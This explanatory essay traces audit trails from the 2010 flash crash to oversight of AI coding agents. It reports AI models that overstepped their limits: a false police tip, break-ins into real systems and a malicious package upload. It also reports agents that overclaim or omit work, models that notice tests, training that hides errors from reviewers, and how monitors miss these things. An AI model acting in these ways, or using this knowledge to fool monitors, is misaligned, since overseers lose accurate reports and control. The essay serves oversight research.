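Financial regulators had to explain a failure at machine speed long before coding agents existed. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed within minutes. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day before it regained much of the loss within about 20 minutes. During this "flash crash", some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

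The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and the futures regulator published their joint findings on September 30, nearly five months after the crash. They traced its start to one large fund's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price.

Computers had recorded the trades and orders as they happened, but the regulators had no single record that connected them. Each exchange had its own data, existing audit trails used different formats, and most didn't identify the customer behind an order. Regulators could ask brokers for customers' names, but the standard form for those requests didn't include the time of each trade. Much of the regulators' work was therefore collecting records and fitting them together.

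The SEC responded to the 2010 crash within three weeks by proposing the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which would track every order in US shares and options from the customer through each broker and exchange until it was filled or cancelled. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the detailed plan in 2016, and brokers began reporting in 2020.

The CAT gave regulators the connected record they had lacked. According to an SEC fact sheet (2026), it also allowed them to retire older systems, such as the Order Audit Trail System. SEC staff used CAT data in their report on the January 2021 surge in GameStop shares. That report took more than eight months, longer than the flash crash report, but it covered weeks of trading and wider policy questions, so the comparison is a poor test of the CAT.

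The CAT would still not fully cover a repeat of the flash crash, because it leaves out futures, where the 2010 sale took place. The order of events can also be uncertain, because the rules allow brokers' clocks to be off by up to 50 milliseconds and trading programs can react to each other faster than that.

The cost of the CAT has long been disputed. According to the fact sheet, its annual costs are well above the 2016 estimate, partly because trading volumes grew more than the SEC expected. In July 2025, a federal court struck down its funding plan, then put the ruling on hold so that the SEC could study the economics, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). In March 2026, the SEC approved cuts that shortened how long the CAT must keep data and limited functions for which regulators had little demand, according to XBRL International's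 *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). This is evidence that an organisation can pay for parts of an audit trail that few people use.

A database that can reconstruct any trade also holds a lot of information about the people trading. When the SEC (2026) opened a full review in April, it listed civil liberties, privacy and cybersecurity among its concerns, along with cost.

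On November 20, the SEC proposed rescinding the rule that created the CAT (Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026)). The SEC would keep the database but take direct control of it (Traders Magazine's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026)) from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it now (Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026)). Congress would fund it, and firms would keep reporting substantially the same data. The public can comment until January 25, 2027.

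Audit records can be useful years later. In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom US prosecutors accused of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. He had allegedly placed large orders of this kind on several days, including the day of the May 2010 flash crash. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud, although how much his orders contributed to the crash is disputed. The regulators' 2010 report on the crash had not mentioned him. His orders were in the market's records, but investigators needed to know what pattern to look for.

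### The police tip that nobody noticed for ten weeks

An incident in July 2026 shows how long a well-recorded action can go unnoticed. Anthropic was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up tasks for itself on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form, which the model used to submit a tip claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing Anthropic's report, notes that the website didn't describe the perpetrator.

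ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip at 11:27 p.m. on July 18. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police nine days after that, on October 7. The police called the delay unacceptable.

At least two records of the tip existed during those weeks. Anthropic had the test's logs, where it eventually found the tip, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, then found it in their website's tip records, marked as spam. It had never reached the homicide investigators. Anthropic and the police had the evidence all along, so shortening the delay would have required a person or program to check the records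 sooner, rather than more detailed logging.

The trail didn't prevent the false tip, which never reached the investigators because it was marked as spam. But the trail worked well for accountability once people read it, because Anthropic could establish which model sent the tip, what it wrote and what instructions it had. Those instructions barred the model from logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms, so part of the fault lay with whoever wrote the instructions. A monitor that only looked for broken instructions might have passed this session, since the model could submit a form without clearly breaking any of them.

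The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations, a precaution that works without anyone reading a log, until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

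### When AI reads the logs

People can't read everything that agents record, so companies increasingly have AI do it. Anthropic described the largest published example in September, when it assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given it to them.

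Anthropic found the first three incidents by having an agent search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts that also belonged in that group. Staff found the set in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation group. It contained a fourth incident, a break-in from January that had been on record for about seven months.

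Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would need more than 70 years of full-time work.

At this scale, even a very accurate AI reader leaves work for people. If it wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 10,000, people would have to check about 920 false alarms. Setting it to flag fewer transcripts would probably make it miss more real incidents. A search also finds mainly what its designers had in mind. Anthropic was looking for break-ins, so a politely worded tip on a public form might not have stood out, even if its transcript was among those searched.

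The records that AI monitors read can also mislead them. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught three of the incidents. Those that examined the models' written reasoning after the event would have missed the worst one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

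Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In July it reported, based largely on what Claude had written, that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the exercise. It later concluded that it had relied too heavily on Claude's statements. The transcripts allowed a better test, because Anthropic could restart the model from a recorded point, change the evidence in front of it and see what it did. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An audit trail can therefore help explain why an agent acted if the company has also kept the model, but the agent's stated reasons are only part of the evidence.

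Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise that the responses from outside systems came from real systems when Anthropic showed them the individual responses without the earlier part of the session. This suggests that a monitor might be harder to mislead if it saw only the agent's actions and their results, without the agent's commentary. Anthropic didn't test such a monitor on these incidents, and removing the commentary would also remove clues about what the agent intended.

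AI can also read each action before it takes effect, which a human would usually be too slow to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to break out of a test environment and unexpected internet access. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the break-ins. AI monitoring can therefore prevent some harm as well as help people find it later, but only if the classifier recognises the action as dangerous.

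A monitor that looked for break-ins would have missed the revenue pipeline's error every month, because the faulty run contained no forbidden action. An AI that checked each run's calculations against the accounting policy could have flagged the March rate before the figure reached the board, but only if someone had given it the rule about refunds.

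## Whether an agent's summary matches its work

An AI monitor can scan millions of log entries, but the accountant who approves the March figure needs something short to read. One option is a derived view, a display that a program computes from the pipeline's code and data by a fixed procedure. The other is an agent-written account, in which the agent describes its own work.

Most agent-written pull requests contain both a derived view and an account of the change. GitHub computes the diff by comparing two versions of the code, so it is a derived view. The description is an account, usually written by the agent that made the change.

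A derived view misleads mainly by leaving things out. Suppose a program draws a dependency graph of the revenue pipeline, with a box for each part and an arrow wherever one part uses another. The graph would show that the refund calculation uses the exchange-rate table, but not whether it takes the rate from the day of the sale or the day of the refund. The program can also have a bug, but people can test it once and then use it on every version of the pipeline.

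An agent's account of its work can also leave things out, or be false. An agent can write that it converts refunds at the exchange rate on the day of the sale when its code does something else, and nothing ensures that the two match. However, an account can include information that no program could work out from the code, such as the fact that nobody told the agent which rate to use.

### Pull request descriptions that don't match the code

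Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, measured how often the two disagree. They took 23,247 closed pull requests by five agents from the dataset that Duma and colleagues used, and gave each description a score between 0 and 1:

s = 0.3 × s_s + 0.4 × s_f + 0.3 × s_t

The signal s_s measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code that changed. s_f measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, were changed, and s_t measures whether its wording fits the type of task. Gong and colleagues counted any description that scored below 0.61 as a mismatch. They chose that threshold because it agreed best with the judgments of two people who had checked 600 of the pull requests by hand.

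With these weights, a description that fails completely on file types scores at most 0.6, which is low enough to make it a mismatch. One that fails completely on either of the other signals can still score 0.7 and pass.

By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) didn't match the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Two people also classified the problems in 432 descriptions that they had judged partly or wholly inaccurate. Of these descriptions, about 45% described changes that the agent hadn't made, 22% left out significant changes, and 19% contained only generic or placeholder text.

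The true share of mismatches is probably higher than 1.7%. In the hand-checked sample, 74% of the descriptions scored as mismatches were real mismatches, but the scoring detected only 55% of the real ones. If those rates held for the whole dataset, there would be about 550 mismatches, or 2.4%. The score also leaves out most of a description's meaning, so an agent could describe the refund rule wrongly and still get a perfect score if the length, file types and wording looked right. The study therefore provides little evidence of how often descriptions contain false statements of this kind.

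Projects accepted 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The mismatched ones that projects merged took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. Both differences remained statistically significant after Gong and colleagues adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

The figures give only weak support for the idea that reviewers noticed the false descriptions and lost trust. Copilot accounts for 234 of the 406 mismatches, and projects accepted just eight of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some of these pull requests were unfinished. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% for mismatched pull requests and 82% for the rest, a much smaller gap. The merge times also depend on a few extreme cases.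 The study's breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 mismatched pull requests that projects merged, and these took about 34 hours to merge on average.

Many of these decisions may not have involved a reader, since Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of the larger dataset. Projects still merged 115 changes with mismatched descriptions. Someone investigating a fault years later may find one of those descriptions in the project's history and believe it.

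Well-organised descriptions aren't necessarily accurate either. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) suggests that clear structure may help reviewers understand a change faster, but notes that it may also be a sign of simpler changes or better code.

### Agents that report work they didn't do

An agent's final report can be wrong about what the agent did, as well as about the result. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or text, then compared each report with the transcript of the session. In two thirds of the runs, the agent never opened some of the files, and in about four fifths of those runs, it didn't tell the user. So in roughly half of all runs, a user relying on the report wouldn't have known the review was incomplete.

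Agents that overclaimed in this way missed planted defects almost twice as often as agents that touched every file. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security audit in which Claude Fable 5 wrote that it had read the full source code of about 100 files, although it had opened only 41 of them. It reported none of the four planted defects, three of which were in files it never opened.

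A program could have shown in seconds that this claim was false by using the session's log to list the files the agent opened. Such a list is a derived view of the agent's conduct and, like other derived views, it leaves things out. It shows that the agent opened a file, but not whether the agent looked for the right problem there.

Other reports are wrong about whether the work is finished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified the false or unsupported claims in agents' reports and found that 69% overstated the agent's success. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done". But the pull request it was supposed to update used a branch (a separate line of development) in a contributor's own copy of the repository, and the agent had uploaded the work to a new branch in the main repository.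 As a result, the person who had asked for the change still didn't have it.

In another case, an agent wrote that a program "should start normally", although its test hadn't used the program's real services. This kind of claim is harder to check from a log because the test did run and pass, and a reader has to know what it covered.

### Obstacles that agents leave out

A report can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that the new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary that the models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". "Known" here means that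 the models had encountered the obstacles and left them out.

Suppose the file with the exchange rates for March 30 is missing when the agent prepares the monthly report. The agent uses the previous day's rates and writes, correctly, that it converted every euro sale to dollars. The accountant has no reason to look for a missing file.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions, which suggests the models can report obstacles when asked. But a company that uses the same models in another tool may have to write its own instructions. Mowshowitz also expects such tests to become more misleading over time, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when OpenAI was testing it. A model that detects a test might report obstacles more fully during the test than in real use.

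A company could also detect some problems without relying on the agent to report them. If the pipeline records each file it tries to open, a program can print the failures next to the agent's report. This works for a missing file, which leaves an error in the log, but not for an obstacle such as an instruction that the agent couldn't interpret.

### Whether explanations make people more careful

Even an accurate explanation could make review worse if people trust it instead of checking the work. An explanation gives the reader claims to compare with the code, but it also gives the impression that somebody has already thought the change through.

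These two effects can work in opposite directions. Suppose reviewers see 100 changes, ten of them wrong. Without explanations, they approve 80% of the good changes and 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they approve 90% of the good ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Correct decisions rise from 78 to 85, but reviewers also approve six wrong changes instead of four. A company that cares mostly about mistakes reaching its accounts would be worse off.

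Rahman and colleagues describe a controlled experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 people did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more confident that it was secure. This evidence is indirect, because the participants were writing code, not reviewing it, and the assistant did much more than explain.

Rahman and colleagues also describe a contrasting experiment, in which Tang and colleagues told some of 28 students that a language model had written the code they were repairing. This increased some kinds of checking and improved some measures of performance. So information about code can make people more careful, at least when it gives them a reason to doubt the code.

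Information may also be more useful when it points people to the parts they need to change. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues on AI code suggestions. Highlighting the parts that a programmer would probably need to edit led to faster and better-targeted edits, but highlighting the parts to which the model had assigned the lowest probability when generating them didn't help. Similarly, a note in an agent's report such as "I guessed the exchange rate for refunds" might be more useful than a general warning that the code may contain errors.

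A direct test of the question would give only some reviewers a written explanation of a faulty change, which none of these experiments did. It would also need to include false explanations, since Gong and colleagues found that agents sometimes describe changes they haven't made.

### Vibe-GUIDE's graph of a codebase

Chou and colleagues built an interface that shows a graph of a project next to the chat with a coding agent. Each box represents something the software does and has a short label in plain language. Arrows between the boxes have labels such as "feeds into". A user can click on a box to see more detail or ask for a change. While the agent works, the boxes for the files it is reading or editing blink, and the boxes for files it changed stay highlighted afterwards.

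A language model writes much of the graph, even though it looks like a derived view. Vibe-GUIDE sends the whole project to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which decides what the main parts are, what to call them, and which files belong to each. The model could draw an arrow that has no basis in the code. It also has to fit the project into about eight boxes, so a large codebase loses more detail than a small one. If someone closes and reopens the project, the model writes the graph from scratch and may choose different names.

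Chou and colleagues randomly assigned eight people to use the graph and eight to use the same tool without it. Everyone had 15 minutes for each of three tasks, which built on one another and extended a Python program for formatting text. Participants then answered questions about the project while they could still look at it.

| Median result | With graph | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the features they had built (out of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
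| Extra time on later tasks, compared with the first | 0.4 min | 4.5 min |
| Trust in the agent (4 to 20) | 17 | 18 |

The comprehension scores were nearly the same, but with so few people the experiment could have missed a substantial advantage for either group. The groups seemed to know different things. Each earned 44 points on these questions, but the graph's users earned 37 for explaining how parts of the program relate, compared with 27 for the chat-only group, which did better at naming exact places in the code. That seems a reasonable trade for the graph's users, since a programmer can search for an exact place but may have to read several files to work out how they fit together.

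The steadier pace is the most promising result. People without the graph slowed down as the project grew, perhaps because they had to work out its structure again for each task. However, Chou and colleagues hadn't planned to test this and looked at many measures, so the result may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 also graded the comprehension answers, and no person graded them independently.

Lower trust could mean that the graph made people appropriately cautious or that the unfamiliar display confused them. Any caution seems to have been limited, since all eight people with the graph admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. When they wanted to check something, they asked for diffs and tests, which the graph didn't provide.

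The experiment can't show whether the graph helps people catch errors, because no faults were planted and all 48 attempts at the tasks passed the researchers' tests. Many participants could also paste the task straight into the chat and wait. Chou and colleagues say they would first change the tasks so that people couldn't delegate them in a single message.

### Charting the agent's plan next to its changes

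Vibe-GUIDE shows where an agent made a change but not why. *Beyond the 'Diff'* proposes to explain why with a chart of the agent's steps, which a reviewer would read next to the diff. Each point on the chart links a piece of the agent's written reasoning to the action that followed (such as editing a file or running a command) and its result.

The company would first write its design rules in a form a program can read, so a detector could compare them with the agent's stated intention at each step. In the product catalogue example, the detector would flag the plan to query the database directly, before anyone merged the change.

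This depends on the agent writing down its intentions. If it wrote only "fetch the products", its stated intention would break no rule, although the code would be just as bad. Training can also change what a model writes in its reasoning. The surrounding software records the agent's actions, so they are more reliable evidence than its written reasons. A check on the code itself, like the automatic checks at OpenAI that control which parts of the program may depend on others, would be more reliable still. The written reasons would be most useful for problems that no rule covers.

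Under the proposal, reviewers should also be able to reconstruct the main steps without help. A "cognitive debt index" would estimate how consistently they manage this and warn the team if they stop. That would address the problem of people approving a change after glancing at a tidy chart, but it would take up some of the time the chart is supposed to save. The paper doesn't test the chart on reviewers and calls for studies that compare it with ordinary code review.

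### The March figure as a workbook and as a summary

The revenue pipeline could have either kind of readable layer. Suppose dollar and euro sales in March came to a combined $460,000. The pipeline subtracted $15,000 for dollar refunds and $42,000 for euro refunds, instead of the correct $44,000 for euro refunds, and reported $403,000.

A program could build the derived view as a new Excel workbook after every run. It would copy in the sales, refunds and exchange rates the pipeline used, and turn each of the pipeline's rules into a formula. The accountant could click on $42,000, trace it to €40,000 and a rate of 1.05, and see that the formula looks up the rate by the refund date instead of the original sale date.

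For the account, the agent could write: "March revenue was $403,000. I converted sales at the rate on the day of the sale and subtracted refunds in the month they were paid." The second sentence is true but leaves out the rate used for refunds, so the accountant can't tell that the March total is $2,000 too high. If the agent had falsely written that it converted everything at the rate on the day of the original sale, the accountant would have approved the wrong figure with more confidence.

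The two would help with different errors:

| Error | Workbook with live formulas | Written summary |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds use the wrong day's rate | Shows it in the formula | Shows it only if the agent states the rule correctly |
| The agent guessed the rule for refunds | Shows the rule but not that it was a guess | Shows it if the agent admits the guess |
| A day's rates were missing, so the agent reused old ones | Shows the same rates on two days but not the reason | Explains it if the agent mentions the missing file |
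| Fifteen sales never reached the pipeline | Hides it, because the list lacks them too | Hides it unless the agent noticed |
| The accounting policy itself is wrong | Shows what the policy does to each sale | May state the policy clearly enough for someone to object |

The workbook describes the pipeline accurately only if its formulas follow the same rules. If an agent writes the formulas separately, it might use the correct exchange rate in the workbook and the wrong one in the pipeline. Excel would then show $401,000 and the pipeline $403,000, which would alert the accountant. But in a month when the rate didn't move, the totals would agree and the workbook would display a rule that the pipeline doesn't follow. It would be safer to store each rule once and generate both the pipeline's code and the workbook's formula from it.

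A visible error can also go unnoticed. The refund rate would be in a lookup formula, and in Anderson's experiment only 6% of people found the error in a formula of that kind. One sentence in the summary would probably help more than a visible formula: "You didn't say which rate to use for refunds, so I used the rate on the day of each refund." An accountant who read that could correct the $2,000 error without opening the workbook.

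The company could therefore ask the agent to list its assumptions and link each one to the formula that applies it, so that the accountant could check the formula against the stated assumption. The agent could still leave an assumption off the list, so somebody would also have to check some of the formulas it didn't mention.

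## Training models to produce work that people can check

An agent is more likely to list its guesses clearly if its developer trained the model to do so. Developers do much of this training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score doesn't depend on readability, the model's work can become harder to read even as the model gets better at the task.

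### Why correct answers can become harder to read

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment that trained a model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for the right final answer. The model became more accurate, but its solutions got longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Many eventually became unintelligible.

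In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

The grader gave clear and confusing solutions the same reward if they ended in the right number. If solving a problem three ways made the answer even slightly more reliable, training would favour doing so, however much it confused the reader. A grader that only runs tests could have the same effect on code. The experiment therefore gives some support to Shavit's forecast of programs that work well but are very hard to read, although it tested only arithmetic.

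### How training for approval can hide errors

A model rewarded for work that people approve of can earn more reward by making fewer errors or by making errors that are harder to notice, because people can only approve what looks right to them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards models in this way. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model trains to score well on those predictions.

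Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on programming problems in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train on, so they first watched how people judged programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They therefore rewarded a small coding model whenever its program passed the two easiest available tests (each problem had an average of 34). This reward matched human judgments (correlation 0.59) almost as closely as two people's judgments matched each other (0.63).

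Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model had written before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more money for correct judgments. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed all the available tests.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
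| Students' judgments that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs that students approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of programs that students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after the model was trained, although hardly any more of the programs were correct. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, up from 540), so they hadn't become careless.

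After training, the incorrect programs were harder to check. They had more complicated logic and fewer helper functions, the short named pieces that show a reader how a program fits together. Students who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, and some incorrect programs passed all of those tests. Before training, incorrect programs had typically failed the first test a student wrote.

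This evidence is old and comes from a small model and only ten students, and the increase in the students' error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The programming training used no human ratings, so the result is as much evidence about weak tests as about human approval. But Wen and colleagues did train on human ratings in a separate reading-comprehension experiment, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points.

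When the researchers rewarded the model for fully correct work instead, it became more accurate, and its errors misled people far less often. A developer who rewards a model for passing a few easy tests may therefore get code with errors that a reviewer's easy tests also miss. More thorough tests should help, even if they don't make the code pleasant to read.

### How prover–verifier training works

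Kirchner and colleagues also tried to reward clarity without asking people for approval. In their method, a strong model called the prover writes solutions, and a much weaker model called the verifier judges them. They hoped that if a solution was clear enough for the verifier to check, a person in a hurry could check it too.

Training goes through several rounds:

1. The researchers train the verifier on solutions to problems with known answers, so that it learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
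2. They train the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns most for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns most for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, including the errors that fooled it, and begin the next round with fresh copies of both models.

Because the verifier learns from these errors, the sneaky prover has to find different ones in the next round. In one of OpenAI's example problems, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third, it had multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and then reached 75 through correct arithmetic, so someone who checked only the arithmetic would have missed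 the error.

To calculate the reward, the researchers take several solutions that the prover wrote for one problem in one role. They subtract the average verifier score from each solution's score to get V′. The reward R is then:

R = (2c − 1) × (2h − 1) × V′, if V′ is above 0

R = −1, otherwise

Here c is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, while h is 1 for the helpful role and 0 for the sneaky role. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1, for an average of 1. They would earn:

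| Solution | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect but convincing | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Correct and convincing | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect and unconvincing | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover gets no reward for a correct solution unless the verifier recognizes it as correct, so training encourages clear writing. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that always put correctness first, but training went less well.

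The verifier has to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. The method worked with a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced poor solutions. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this happened because a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, but they couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

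Although no person had judged solutions during training, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds. By the end they did as well as they had on solutions from the original model, which solved far fewer problems. They seemed to get worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, but that result came from a pilot study with design flaws.

### What readability costs in accuracy

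Training the helpful prover improved accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model rewarded only for correct answers. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

The loss might be avoidable if one model solves the problem and another explains the solution, as Kirchner and colleagues suggested. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver for accuracy alone, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's final answer, and did 99.8% of the time.

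| Model | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier training | 22.3% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |

This comparison probably overstates the translator's advantage. The ordinary prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have caused much of its loss. They observed that the translated solutions became shorter and better organised, but didn't test whether people could check them.

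The translator preserves the answer but not necessarily the solver's reasoning. In mathematics this does little harm, because a valid argument that the answer is 45 is valid even if the solver never used it. It matters more for a revenue report, where the translation, like other agent-written accounts, may leave something out. A translator could turn the agent's work into a clear calculation of $403,000 without mentioning that the agent had guessed the exchange rate for refunds.

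These experiments did not test either method on code. Kirchner and colleagues named coding as a next step, and thorough test suites could supply the known answers that training needs. But a maths solution only has to convince a reader that its answer is right, whereas a company also needs to be able to change its code later. A weaker model might be able to confirm that a program works without being able to modify it, so a developer who wanted maintainable code would have to reward maintainability separately.

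### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can reveal that a model is taking a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task. StrongDM's agents took such a shortcut when they wrote code that just returned "true". A developer might be tempted to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut like this.

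Google did something like this by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any model that Google released.

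During training, the model discussed shortcuts less openly, using related terms 61% less often. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned openly would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Someone who judged progress by the words in the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement even though its behavior got worse.

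In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, though it comes from one small pair of runs. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The finding doesn't rule out rewarding readable work. Google's penalty discouraged the model from mentioning a shortcut, but a reward for a clear and complete report could encourage an agent to disclose problems if the grader compared the report with the log and gave credit for every problem the agent admitted. Suppose an agent writes, "I guessed the exchange rate for refunds." Deducting points for this sentence would train the agent to leave it out. The grader could instead encourage disclosure by finding the guess in the code and deducting more points when the report doesn't mention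 it.

That still requires a grader that can find the guess without the agent's help. It also makes sense to base the reward on the final report and not on the reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues recommended this separation in 2024 because they worried that pressure on the reasoning could reduce accuracy and encourage a model to hide its intentions. Their own experiment didn't separate the two, since the solution that the verifier judged was also the model's reasoning.

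### Whether to keep models' reasoning in human language

Models may also stop writing down much of their reasoning because they no longer need to. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model can do only a limited amount of reasoning in one step of computation, so it solves a hard problem by writing an intermediate result and reading it back as input for the next step. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that stays in the model's internal numbers. People can't read these numbers, just as they couldn't read vectors that agents passed to each other.

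On September 1, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had improved its forthcoming Astra model with a technique that would also make it reveal less of its "thinking". The technique, recurrent depth, lets a model do more calculation internally before it writes anything. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Hashim quotes, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

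Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, argued that OpenAI was about to cross a red line, since better monitoring might have prevented an earlier security incident at the company. OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable, according to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

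Some researchers want AI companies to agree not to build models that do long reasoning outside human language. Supporters say a rule about a model's design can be precise, because engineers can define mathematically how much step-by-step computation a model may do before it produces text. A company would also know whether a design was allowed before spending heavily on training it.

Critics of a ban point out that the design is only one source of the problem. Larger models of the same design can do more reasoning without writing it down, and long training can make written reasoning harder to understand. A ban could also rule out a design that people could monitor well by other means, such as tools that interpret a model's internal numbers.

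They would instead require companies to show that they can monitor their models. Before using a new model, even internally, a company would test whether the model could carry out a harmful task without the monitor detecting it. The monitor could use any tool that the company uses in practice. A company that failed the test could improve its monitoring or return to a more readable design. One advantage is that both sides would have to produce evidence. Anyone who believes that hidden reasoning is harmless, for example, would have to show that the monitor still works.

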